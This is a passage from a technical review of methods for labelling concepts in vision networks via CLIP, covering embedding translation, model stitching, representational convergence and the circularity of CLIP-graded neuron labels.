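They attribute this mainly to the length of CLIP's embeddings. A map into CLIP predicts 512 numbers from 2,048, while the reverse map has to predict 2,048 numbers from 512. The reverse map's outputs fill at most a 512-dimensional slice of the larger space, whatever its weights, so it can't reproduce variation outside that slice. For the same reason, vision transformers with embeddings shorter than CLIP's are harder to translate into CLIP.

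The modality gap is probably a second reason. The regression learns only from CLIP's image embeddings, so a map out of CLIP has to translate text embeddings unlike any in its training data, whereas a map into CLIP doesn't have to translate text embeddings at all.

One alternative is to fit a map directly to text embeddings. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, ZSNLE, which maps CLIP's text embeddings into the space of the classifier's weight vectors. ZSNLE uses a small multi-layer network, so the map need not be affine.

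### What a good fit shows

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that existing vision models already encode many human concepts, and that translation just makes them accessible. They restrict the map to affine functions so that it adds as little as possible. An affine map can only add up what the embedding already contains in linear form, so it couldn't recognise a bird from raw pixels, for example. They also reject the comparison with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, because the target network never changes.

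Even so, an affine map can learn a lot from the images used to fit it. Take a phrase with text embedding $T$. Before the cosine divides by the vectors' lengths, the translated score is

$$T\cdot\bigl(W^{\top}f(x)+b\bigr)=(WT)\cdot f(x)+T\cdot b$$

The translation therefore assigns the phrase a direction, $WT$, in the target network's space. With least squares, combining the 512 regressions using the weights in $T$ gives the same result as a single regression on the combined quantity. So $WT$ is the direction we would get by training a linear model to predict CLIP's score for the phrase, $T\cdot I(x)$, from the target network's embedding.

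Text-to-Concept is thus equivalent to training a linear regression for every possible phrase at once, with CLIP's scores in place of labels. Each regression will use anything in the embedding that predicts CLIP's score on ImageNet, including features that merely occur alongside the concept.

For example, suppose a target network's embedding encodes only an image's ImageNet class. An affine map could send each class to the average CLIP embedding of its images. The map's $R^2$ would be the share of variation in CLIP's embeddings that lies between classes, and its retained accuracy could exceed 100%. The map would even rank animal classes correctly by how often the animals appear in trees, although the target network doesn't represent trees.

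Real networks do better than this. Moayeri and colleagues used a self-supervised ResNet to rank ImageNet's classes by similarity to "in a tree", and then to rank the images within the top classes. The most similar images clearly showed an animal in a tree, and the least similar didn't. The class can't explain differences between its own images, but something else that varies among them could, such as the presence of leaves.

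Here is a made-up case in which this happens. The target network has two relevant features, leaf texture and bird shape, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. It has no information about where an animal is. CLIP is always right about "in a tree", scoring 1 if the animal is in a tree and 0 if not. We fit the map on 100 images:

| Fitting images | Number | In a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, with leaves | 30 | 30 |
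| Other animal, with leaves | 10 | 6 |
| Bird, no leaves | 10 | 4 |
| Other animal, no leaves | 50 | 0 |

The best-fitting translated score is 0.6 for leaves plus 0.4 for a bird. This equals the proportion of animals in trees in every row, so no other use of the two features could fit better. $R^2$ is 0.80, and the AUROC is 0.98. Both would stay about the same on held-out images with the same mixture of animals and leaves. To expose the problem, we need images that break the pattern:

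| New image | In a tree? | Translated score |
|---|---|---|
| Thrush on a lawn covered in leaves | No | 1.0 |
| Deer behind a bush | No | 0.6 |
| Crow in a bare tree | Yes | 0.4 |
| Cat in a bare tree | Yes | 0 |

The ranking is now exactly backwards. We should also score these images with CLIP, because if it gets them wrong too, the translation may not be at fault. If CLIP gets them right, the network may lack the concept, as it does here, or it may represent the concept in features that the regression barely used because leaves and birds predicted the score well enough. We can tell these apart by refitting the map with many such images included. If the translated scores are still wrong on new images, a linear map can't recover the concept from the embedding.

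A high overall $R^2$ can also hide a poor fit for a particular concept. If the direction for "in a tree" accounts for 1% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, a map that misses it completely loses only 0.01 of $R^2$. Reporting the fit separately for each phrase would be more informative.

Retained accuracy has a more serious weakness, which appears in a related technique called model stitching. A stitch is a small trained layer that connects the first part of one network, the sender, to the last part of another, the receiver. Many researchers treated high accuracy in a stitched network as evidence that the two networks represent similar information. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitches could work well even from a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspected that the stitches were finding a different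 representation from the one the receiver expected, and that it happened to give similar results.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks whose information they controlled. The receiver had learned to recognise greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy, and the sender had learned to classify plain patches of colour. They trained and tested the stitch only on colour patches, so no information about digit shapes could reach the receiver. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, because the stitch had learned to turn each colour into something the receiver classifies as a digit. When they replaced the sender with random noise clustered around ten random points, a receiver trained on digits still reached its full accuracy.

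These results show that retained accuracy alone can't establish that two networks share concepts. They apply only partly to Text-to-Concept, because Smith and colleagues trained the stitch to produce the right classes, while Moayeri and colleagues fit their map to CLIP's embedding of each image. Matching embeddings is a stricter requirement, but it doesn't help when the cue and the concept always occur together. If every 7 in the fitting images were green, a regression could map "green" to the average embedding of a 7.

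One control is to fit the same map from a network with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests this to measure how much a stitch learns by itself. If a random network gets nearly the same AUROC for "in a tree", the trained network's AUROC is poor evidence that training gave it the concept. A 2026 proposal, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, attributes the failure to stitching ignoring invariances, which are changes to an input that leave a network's representation the same. For example, changing the digit in an image should change a digit classifier's output but not a colour classifier's. The images that break the pattern in the example above test for the same kind of difference.

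Geometric measures such as $R^2$ can't fully replace tests of behaviour either. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) notes that purely geometric measures of embeddings can miss changes that strongly affect a network's performance, and can react to changes that don't affect it.

### Translating only what drives the prediction

Even an accurate translation describes the whole image, most of which may not affect the network's prediction. Yamauchi and colleagues show a picture that a classifier correctly labels "cat" but Text-to-Concept describes as "cushions", because cushions dominate the scene. Their own method, TEXTER, uses the same affine map but changes its input.

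TEXTER first finds the six units that contribute most to the prediction. For vision transformers, it selects them from the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, an added network that represents the embedding as many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then generates an image that strongly activates the six units, runs this image through the classifier and translates the resulting embedding into CLIP's space. For the cat, the closest description is "whisker spots".

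This assumes that a map fitted on photographs also works for artificial images, which may produce embeddings unlike any in the fitting set. The candidate descriptions also make plausible answers likely. A language model writes 100 of them from the name of the predicted class, and a vision-language model adds 30 after seeing the image and the class name. A list written for "cat" will contain many cat features, so a plausible phrase can rank first even if the translation is poor.

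### Into CLIP and back

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use translation to find which concepts a prediction depends on. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts sufficient to preserve the prediction when the method erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, so a set no longer counts as an explanation if any concept is removed from it. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was an abductive explanation.

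To test a set of concepts, the method works as follows:

1. The target network's encoder turns the image into an embedding.
2. An affine map carries the embedding into CLIP's space.
3. An erasure procedure removes the chosen concepts there, using directions from CLIP's text network.
4. A second affine map, fitted separately, carries the edited embedding back.
5. The target network's final layer makes a new prediction from it.

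To reduce the modality gap, Canizales and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from image embeddings and the average text embedding from text embeddings.

This procedure demands much more of the maps than Text-to-Concept does. It isn't enough for the translated embedding to predict CLIP's scores. An edit in CLIP's space must also remove the corresponding concept from the target network's embedding, and leave everything else alone. In the simplest case, erasing a concept with unit-length direction $T$ from a CLIP embedding $e$ means subtracting $(T\cdot e)\,T$. If $V$ is the matrix of the map back, the target network's embedding then changes by

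$$-(T\cdot e)\,V^{\top}T$$

The second regression determines what the erasure removes from the target network. If leaves usually appear with trees in the fitting images, and the rest of CLIP's embedding doesn't account for them, $V^{\top}T$ will include leaf texture. Erasing "tree" could then change a prediction that depended on leaves rather than trees.

Canizales and colleagues checked their maps with concept directions trained inside the target network on human-labelled images, so the check is largely independent of CLIP's text embeddings. A reading near 1 means the concept is present, and one near 0 means it's absent. For a set of images with wheels but no ears, the "wheels" reading was 0.92. It fell only to 0.79 after they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and translated back, and to 0.84 when they erased "ears" instead. Erasing a concept that wasn't in the images therefore caused a drop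 more than half as large as erasing "wheels" did.

Translating embeddings into CLIP and back can lower a concept's reading even when nothing is erased. In VGG19, a larger relative of VGG-16, one set of images had a reading of 0.99 for "horns". This fell to 0.44 after the round trip alone, and to 0.28 when Canizales and colleagues also erased "horns". In ResNet-18, the corresponding readings were 0.77, 0.65 and 0.42. VGG19's 4,096 numbers have to be compressed into CLIP's 512, which probably explains much of the difference between the two models. Canizales and colleagues nevertheless count their checks as passed. One check requires only that erasing a concept lowers its reading, however slightly.

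Errors in the maps can therefore be mistaken for properties of the target network. VGG19 produced the most explanations with irrelevant concepts, and Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that this may come from the maps rather than from VGG19 relying on spurious cues. They also found that the most common explanations for a behaviour were mostly stable between two separate halves of the images, so these explanations are unlikely to be due to chance. But both halves passed through the same maps, so any systematic error would appear in both.

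The abductive explanations also assume that restoring an erased concept never changes a prediction that already matches the original. Without this assumption, the method would have to test every combination of the remaining concepts. The assumption held in 53% to 99% of random trials, depending on the network and the behaviour. The researchers prove that contrastive explanations don't need it.

### Doing without CLIP

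Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to any reliance on CLIP. They argue that when CLIP supplies the concept annotations, we interpret the target network through CLIP's notion of similarity instead of the network's own. They also criticise Text-to-Concept for discarding the classifier's output probabilities, which reflect how the network relates the classes.

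Their method, TextUnlock, translates the target network's embedding into the space of a text encoder that has never seen an image. The map is a small multi-layer network, so it isn't affine. Its training data are ImageNet's images, the class names and the classifier's own predictions. For each image, let $o_i$ be the probability that the original classifier gives to class $i$, and let $s_i$ be the cosine between the translated embedding and the text embedding of "an image of a" followed by the class name. Training minimises

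$$-\sum_i o_i\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

which pushes the translated embedding to reproduce the classifier's probabilities, including its uncertainty between similar classes. Across 40 classifiers, this cost about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on average. The cosine with any other word then serves as a concept score. A bottleneck model built from these scores for a ResNet-50 reached 73.9% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

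The close match in accuracy shows that the map preserves information about classes, but not that the scores for other words reflect what the network detects, because those words don't appear in training. Sammani and colleagues rely on the text encoder to place related words near each other, such as "goldfish", "fins" and "orange". But suppose the map sent every picture of a goldfish exactly to the text embedding for "goldfish". Every such picture would then get the same high score for "fins", even if no fins were visible or the network had never learned to detect them. The method would have replaced CLIP's associations with the text encoder's.

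Moayeri and colleagues had tried a similar objective, training an affine map with true class labels and CLIP's text embeddings. Compared with their usual regression, this improved zero-shot accuracy by about 5% on tasks related to ImageNet but lowered it by about 11% on unrelated tasks such as recognising textures. They warn that a map trained this way can discard information that doesn't help separate the classes.

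Sammani and colleagues have some evidence that their map carries more than class names. They used it to caption photographs of everyday scenes, many of which contain things that aren't ImageNet classes, such as people. With a ResNet-50, their captions scored 15.9 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, while those from the CLIP-based ZeroCap scored 14.6. ZeroCap did better on two other measures, which Sammani and colleagues attribute to the style of its captions.

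Their dumbbell example shows why the source of a score matters. The top concept for one picture was "lift arm on the side", which they interpret as a bias the classifier learned from training images in which an arm is usually lifting the dumbbell. They may well be right, since other researchers have documented that bias. But a text encoder would also associate dumbbells with lifting, whatever the classifier had learned. Pictures of dumbbells lying on an empty floor could help decide between the two explanations. If the classifier still recognises the dumbbell and the score for "lift arm" stays just as high, the score probably comes from the text encoder.

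## Do separately trained models have the same concepts?

A linear translation can fit well even if the target network lacks the concept. This would matter less if capable models all ended up with the same concepts, since CLIP's words would then fit the target network about as well as they fit CLIP. The argument runs as follows:

1. Separately trained models come to represent images in similar ways as they become more capable.
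2. If two models represent images in similar ways, each concept in one has a counterpart in the other.
3. CLIP's text network has a word or phrase for each of these concepts.
4. A word that fits the concept in CLIP therefore also names it in the target network.

According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), most recent methods for aligning models or extracting concepts implicitly assume that one underlying process generates all the data and that training recovers it.

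### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different objectives and different training data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. They also argue that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

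They derive the result for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns which observations tend to occur close together, by telling true pairs from false ones much as CLIP does. With enough data, the product of two observations' embeddings approaches the following quantity, plus a constant:

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

This measures how much more likely $a$ becomes when $b$ is nearby. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, images and captions have the same co-occurrence probabilities, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same $K$. One model's embeddings would then be a rotated and shifted copy of the other's, and every concept direction in one would have an exact match in the other.

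Real data don't meet this condition. Many captions fit the same photograph, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image conveys a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore measure how far real models agree, using mutual nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, the measure finds the $k$ inputs closest to it in model A, $N_k^A(i)$, and in model B, $N_k^B(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

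$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With $k=10$ and 1,024 image-caption pairs, an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or poor alignment.

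The hypothesis may also not cover the usual target networks. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among models that do well at many tasks, while many target networks only classify scenes or ImageNet photographs. In their comparisons, CLIP's agreement with language models was lower after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification.

### What survives the re-tests

Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to the width and depth of the models. Width mainly affects measures such as linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' centred embeddings, with one row per input, then

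$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of embeddings is a rotated copy of the other. But even unrelated random embeddings score above zero, and the score grows with the length of the embeddings relative to the number of inputs. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each offer 900 chances of a high score.

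Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data so that each image is paired with a random caption, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They find the threshold $s_0$ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$ to $(s-s_0)/(1-s_0)$, or to zero if this is negative. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 would become 0.14.

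Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but find little evidence that models converge on the overall layout or on the distances between inputs.

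*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this changes two things at once by comparing local neighbours with global distances. The paper introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances between models. For each model, it connects all the inputs using the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links two models share. After the same correction, this score also rises with capability, and it ranks the 204 pairs in almost exactly the same order as mutual nearest neighbours does.

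Agreement drops when You and colleagues also require the shared links to have similar lengths. In the local version, it falls to 39% of its original level under a fairly loose requirement and to 6% under a stricter one. Under the stricter requirement, a 1% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 37%, so some drop was inevitable. Larger models' advantage also shrinks as the requirement tightens, which is more informative than the drop itself.

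Both re-tests kept the original 1,024 image-caption pairs. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be some other vehicle because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. The score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k=10$ neighbours, but stayed stable when $k$ grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1%. The two models therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

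Koepke and colleagues found much more agreement between models of the same kind. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. One of these pairs was CLIP's image network and DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. This comparison is the most relevant to labelling with CLIP, which matches the target network to CLIP's image network and relies on CLIP's training to connect images to words. The models have much in common, although 38% of nearest neighbours differed even in the best pair. The result is less encouraging for methods such as TextUnlock, which rely on a text encoder trained without images.

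### How a high score can hide a missing concept

As with $R^2$, we can't tell from even a near-perfect score on these measures whether two models share a particular concept. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, such as "outdoors" and "contains an animal", and 1,024 images, one for each combination. Model B represents an image with ten numbers, each equal to 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not. Model A uses the same ten numbers plus an eleventh, which is 0.9 if the image has a watermark and 0 if not. Ten images have watermarks, and each feature is present in exactly five of them, so no feature is correlated with the watermark.

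In both models, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the ten images that differ from it in exactly one feature. In model A, a difference in the watermark adds 0.81 to the squared distance, less than the 1 that a second differing feature would add, so the watermark never changes which images are nearest.

| Comparison of models A and B | Score |
|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 1 |
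| Linear CKA | 0.99995 |
| Share of A's total variance that a linear map from B predicts | 0.997 |
| Share of the watermark feature's variance that this map predicts | 0 |

The watermark accounts for only 0.3% of model A's variance. CKA gives it even less weight, because CKA squares the entries of each matrix. If A is the target network and B the reference model, we can't use B to name the watermark feature. A may still use that feature, as Dreyer and colleagues' ResNet-50 used its watermark unit.

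In real models too, a few strong directions can dominate the score. On ImageNet photographs and their captions, Koepke and colleagues found that three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. With only those three, distances between images in a vision model correlated at 0.75 with distances between captions in a language model. With all directions, the correlation fell to 0.55. Each model used the weaker directions consistently, so they weren't just noise, but the two models arranged them differently.

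### Comparing models one concept at a time

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) compared 14 vision models with 14 language models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many pictures, and separately averaged a language model's embeddings of the word in many Wikipedia sentences. They fitted a rotation from one space to the other on 70% of the concepts, then used it to look for the remaining concepts among 79,059 words.

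For the best pairs of models, the correct word was among the 100 nearest about 64% of the time, compared with less than 1% for every baseline. It was among the ten nearest for at most about a fifth of concepts. Li and colleagues note that the 100 nearest words correspond roughly to a broad class of meanings, which fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that the agreement is coarse.

The study's main limitation is that fitting the rotation requires pictures that people have already matched to words, so it can test only concepts that have a name and a set of pictures. It can't discover a concept that one model has and the other lacks. Averaging over many pictures also removes the differences between pictures of the same concept.

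Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, start from a model's own concepts instead. Their method, RSVC, takes one class at a time, cuts its images into patches and records the first model's activations in a matrix $A_1$ with one row per patch. It then splits this matrix into two smaller ones:

$$A_1\approx U_1W_1$$

Each of the ten rows of $W_1$ is a concept direction, and the matching column of $U_1$ gives that concept's strength in every patch. A regression then predicts each column of $U_1$ from the second model's activations, with a penalty that favors using few units. The concept's similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths on new images.

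Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks on bird photographs, some with an added pink square. For the first network, the square appeared only on pictures of common eiders, a duck species, and on 70% of those, so it helped to identify them. For the second, it appeared at random on half of all pictures. The first network learned a pink-square concept, but the second network's activations could not predict it (the correlation was about zero). Two other concepts, for the duck's plumage and the water behind it, were predicted well. A feature can evidently appear often in training without the network learning to represent it, and this applies to CLIP as well.

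Between ordinary ImageNet models, the correlation between a concept's predicted and actual strength was above 0.6 for most concepts. But a correlation of 0.6 means the prediction accounts for only 36% of the variation in strength, so many of these concepts may carry over only in part. The average correlation was 0.80 between DINO and MAE, two vision models first trained without labels in different ways and then trained further on birds. It was 0.89 between two copies of DINO whose bird training differed only in its random seed. The correlations fall short of 1 partly because of the method, since a model's activations don't perfectly predict even its own extracted concepts.

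Several concepts that mattered to one model's decisions carried over poorly:

- A ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The regression from a small vision transformer responded to weight plates and gym equipment instead.
- The same transformer had a concept for mixed fruit that included strawberries, which the ResNet-50's activations couldn't reproduce.
- DINO had a separate concept for a blue jay's tail, and MAE apparently did not.

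Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether such differences affect behaviour by replacing a concept's actual strengths with the predicted ones and rerunning the model's final layer. Worse predictions changed the output more for important concepts but made no difference for unimportant ones.

Training data also affected which concepts a model had. A network trained on both birds and cars had a concept for the racing stripe on a Shelby Mustang. A network trained only on birds couldn't reproduce this concept, and its car-related concepts combined the presence of a car with a colour, such as orange.

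The proportion of shared concepts has no single correct value because it depends on how many concepts are extracted. When Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted 20 concepts per class instead of 10, the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. The descriptions of the concepts are less certain than the correlations, because they come from people looking at the patches or from ChatGPT-4o. A high correlation can also come from something that merely accompanies the concept, like the leaves in the earlier tree example.

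Language models show partial overlap too. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a shared space for several language models and a single dictionary of 32,768 features within it. For 590 of these features, the study compared the sets of inputs that activate the feature most in different models. The median overlap (the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.569. Because the dictionary was fitted to several models together, it probably favours features they share.

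### Concepts without a word

Even if the target network and CLIP share a concept, there may be no word for it. Researchers have studied this problem most directly in chess, using AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and many human chess concepts. This is good evidence for some convergence, since AlphaZero couldn't have copied the concepts from people, but a search for human concepts can't find concepts that people lack.

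Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts in AlphaZero without using human labels. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences it had considered, and looked for a vector with as few non-zero entries as possible whose dot product with AlphaZero's activations was higher along the preferred sequence. They kept vectors that helped another AI system learn to play similar positions and that captured something present in AlphaZero's games but not in grandmasters'.

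In one example, most players would use a rook to continue a direct attack on the king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify.

Schut and colleagues therefore taught the concepts through examples instead of names. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied positions with AlphaZero's solutions and then chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Practice could explain part of the improvement, because the study compared the players with their own earlier performance. The novelty test compares games rather than vocabularies, so a new combination of familiar ideas can pass it. The researchers report that many of the concepts were such combinations.

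In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that we need new words for such concepts. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI researchers found in a language model in 2017. Its activation tracks whether a text is positive or negative, but because the name is familiar, we are inclined to assume that the unit matches the human concept of sentiment. With a new word such as "sentiment-M", where M stands for machine, we would be more likely to remember that the two probably differ in ways we haven't yet discovered. Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that making models larger will remove such differences, since models that surpass people may develop more concepts that people lack.

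One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if we use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but consider long descriptions too cumbersome. For labelling units, a long description has the advantage that we can test it. For example, we can collect pictures of "hands lifting a barbell" and see whether the unit responds. We can't do this with a new word until someone defines it.

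Hewitt and colleagues tried to teach a new word to Gemma, an open language model from Google. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them itself. The researchers then trained only the new word's embedding, so that asking for a response that was "good" in this new sense favoured the high-scoring ones. Responses requested as "extremely good" averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The word steers the model to some extent, but we can't learn from the scores what Gemma's concept of "good" consists of. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), has language models describe their new words, so the explanation again relies on existing vocabulary.

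When no phrase matches a unit in a vision model well, a regression like the one in RSVC could help show whether the word list lacks the right phrase or CLIP lacks the concept. CLIP's score for any phrase is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's embedding, so no phrase can match the unit's activations more closely than the best weighted sum. If a regression on CLIP's image embeddings reaches a correlation of only 0.4 with the unit on new images, no word list will produce a much better match, and CLIP is the wrong reference model for that unit. If the regression reaches 0.9 and the best phrase only 0.4, CLIP's embeddings contain the information needed to predict the unit, and a better description may exist.

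## What is circular, and when the circle does harm

A label based on a close match between a unit and a phrase in CLIP relies on a comparison between two models, and critics often call such labels circular. The word "circular" covers three ways a label can depend on the reference model, and they differ in the harm they do.

### Three dependences on the reference model

The reference model limits which labels a unit can get, since a method can't separate two words that CLIP scores alike. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their method works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well, and may not work on networks that classify astronomical images, for example. This dependence isn't really circular, because the target network's activations still determine which of the available words the method picks. It does harm when the right word isn't available and the method returns the nearest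 wrong one.

The reference model's score also stands in for the concept, because nobody checks which probing images really contain snow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 earlier ways of evaluating labels into one framework and sorts them partly by the source of their concept labels: people, an existing labelled dataset, a generator whose prompt serves as the label, or a model that supplies surrogate labels. If CLIP gives ski equipment a high score for "snow", a unit that responds to skis can get the label "snow", and the matching procedure won't reveal the mistake.

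Finally, the reference model or a close relative may grade the finished label. Bouanani and colleagues, for example, grade CLIP's choices partly with SigLIP. Like CLIP, SigLIP learned from images and text from the web, so the two probably share some mistakes. A shared mistake can lead CLIP to choose a wrong label and SigLIP to grade that label highly, which is circular in the strict sense.

### The argument against borrowed labels

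The case against labels borrowed from CLIP runs as follows:

1. A labelling method gives a unit the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's activations.
2. A high CLIP score for a word doesn't guarantee that the image shows what the word means.
3. A good match therefore shows only that the target network and CLIP respond to the same images.
4. A grade from CLIP or a close relative measures the same agreement again.
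5. So neither the match nor the grade gives us any reason to think that the unit responds to the concept in its label.

The description of the method is accurate, but it leaves out the target network's role. CLIP does not affect that network's activations, and if a unit responded to images at random, even its best word would usually match it poorly. With a suitable cut-off, the method can leave such a unit unlabeled.

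CLIP is sometimes wrong, but it is still useful if we know how often. We can measure its accuracy for any concept that people recognise in photographs, so we can investigate the gap between its score and the concept. But we only know its accuracy for concepts that somebody has checked. We can learn little about its scores for "rusty" or "crowded" from its accuracy on ImageNet's classes.

The best reply to the argument is that the agreement between the two networks also needs an explanation. CLIP's training did not involve the target network, so if both respond to the same hundred photographs out of 50,000, the cause is very likely something in the photographs. However, this reply doesn't identify the cause, which could be snow, skis or the flat light of an overcast day.

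The objection to grading holds for CLIP itself, because having CLIP grade a label on the same images it used to choose that label adds almost no evidence. A related model that makes partly different mistakes does add some evidence, and we can estimate how much by comparing its grades with those of an unrelated grader.

The conclusion is therefore too strong, because a match gives us some reason to accept a label. But that reason can be much weaker than the size of the match suggests.

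### How little two correlations can guarantee

It is tempting to reason that if a unit correlates with CLIP's score for "snow", and the score correlates with snow, then the unit must correlate with snow. This doesn't follow. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between unit and score, and $r_2$ the correlation between score and concept, both over the same images. The correlation $r$ between unit and concept then lies in this range:

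$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}\ \le\ r\ \le\ r_1r_2+\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

To see why, we can treat the unit's activations as a list with one number per image, subtract the average and scale the list to length 1. We do the same for the scores and the concept. The correlation between two lists is then the cosine of the angle between them. If the unit is at an angle $\alpha$ from the scores, and the scores are at an angle $\beta$ from the concept, then the unit is at most $\alpha+\beta$ from the concept, so their correlation is at least $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$.

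A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees. Two such angles can add up to 91.1 degrees, which gives a correlation of −0.02:

$$0.7\times0.7-\sqrt{0.51\times0.51}=0.49-0.51=-0.02$$

The lower limit on the correlation between the unit and the concept is above zero only if $r_1^2+r_2^2$ is greater than 1, so two equal correlations must each exceed about 0.71. Two correlations of 0.7 are therefore compatible with a unit that is uncorrelated with the concept. Two correlations of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least $0.81-0.19=0.62$.

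Suppose, for example, that snow and skis raise CLIP's score for "snow" equally, and that the unit responds only to skis.

| Image | Contains snow | Score for "snow" | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snowy field | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ski shop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ski slope | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ski unit correlates with the score at 0.71, but its correlation with snow is exactly zero. The score also correlates with snow at 0.71, so a unit that responded only to snow would match the score equally well. We couldn't tell the two units apart from the score alone.

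This is the worst case. If the part of the unit's behaviour that the score doesn't predict is unrelated to the part of the concept that the score misses, the correlation between unit and concept is $r_1r_2$, which is 0.49 for two correlations of 0.7. To find out which case applies, we need snow labels for the images that don't come from CLIP. With those labels we could compute the correlation directly and wouldn't need the bound.

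Real correlations are usually far too low for the bound to help. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, correlated units' activations with SigLIP's scores for the units' labels. For eight methods that give each unit a single concept, applied to two networks, the average correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. Even at 0.30, SigLIP's score would have to correlate with the true concept at more than 0.95 to guarantee that the unit correlates positively with that concept. With correlations this low, multiplying the unit's correlation with SigLIP's score by that score's correlation with the concept can't justify a label. The label may still be right, since a unit can detect a concept and still vary a great deal among images without it.

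### Comparing graders

Oikarinen and Weng graded CLIP-Dissect partly with CLIP. They measured how close each method's labels for a ResNet-50's output units came to the true class names, once with CLIP's text encoder and once with mpnet, a sentence encoder that isn't part of CLIP. Higher numbers mean closer labels.

| Method | Graded by CLIP | Graded by mpnet |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.6929 | 0.2952 |
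| MILAN | 0.7080 | 0.2788 |
| CLIP-Dissect, Broden's words | 0.7393 | 0.4201 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 3,000 words | 0.7456 | 0.4161 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 words | 0.7900 | 0.5257 |

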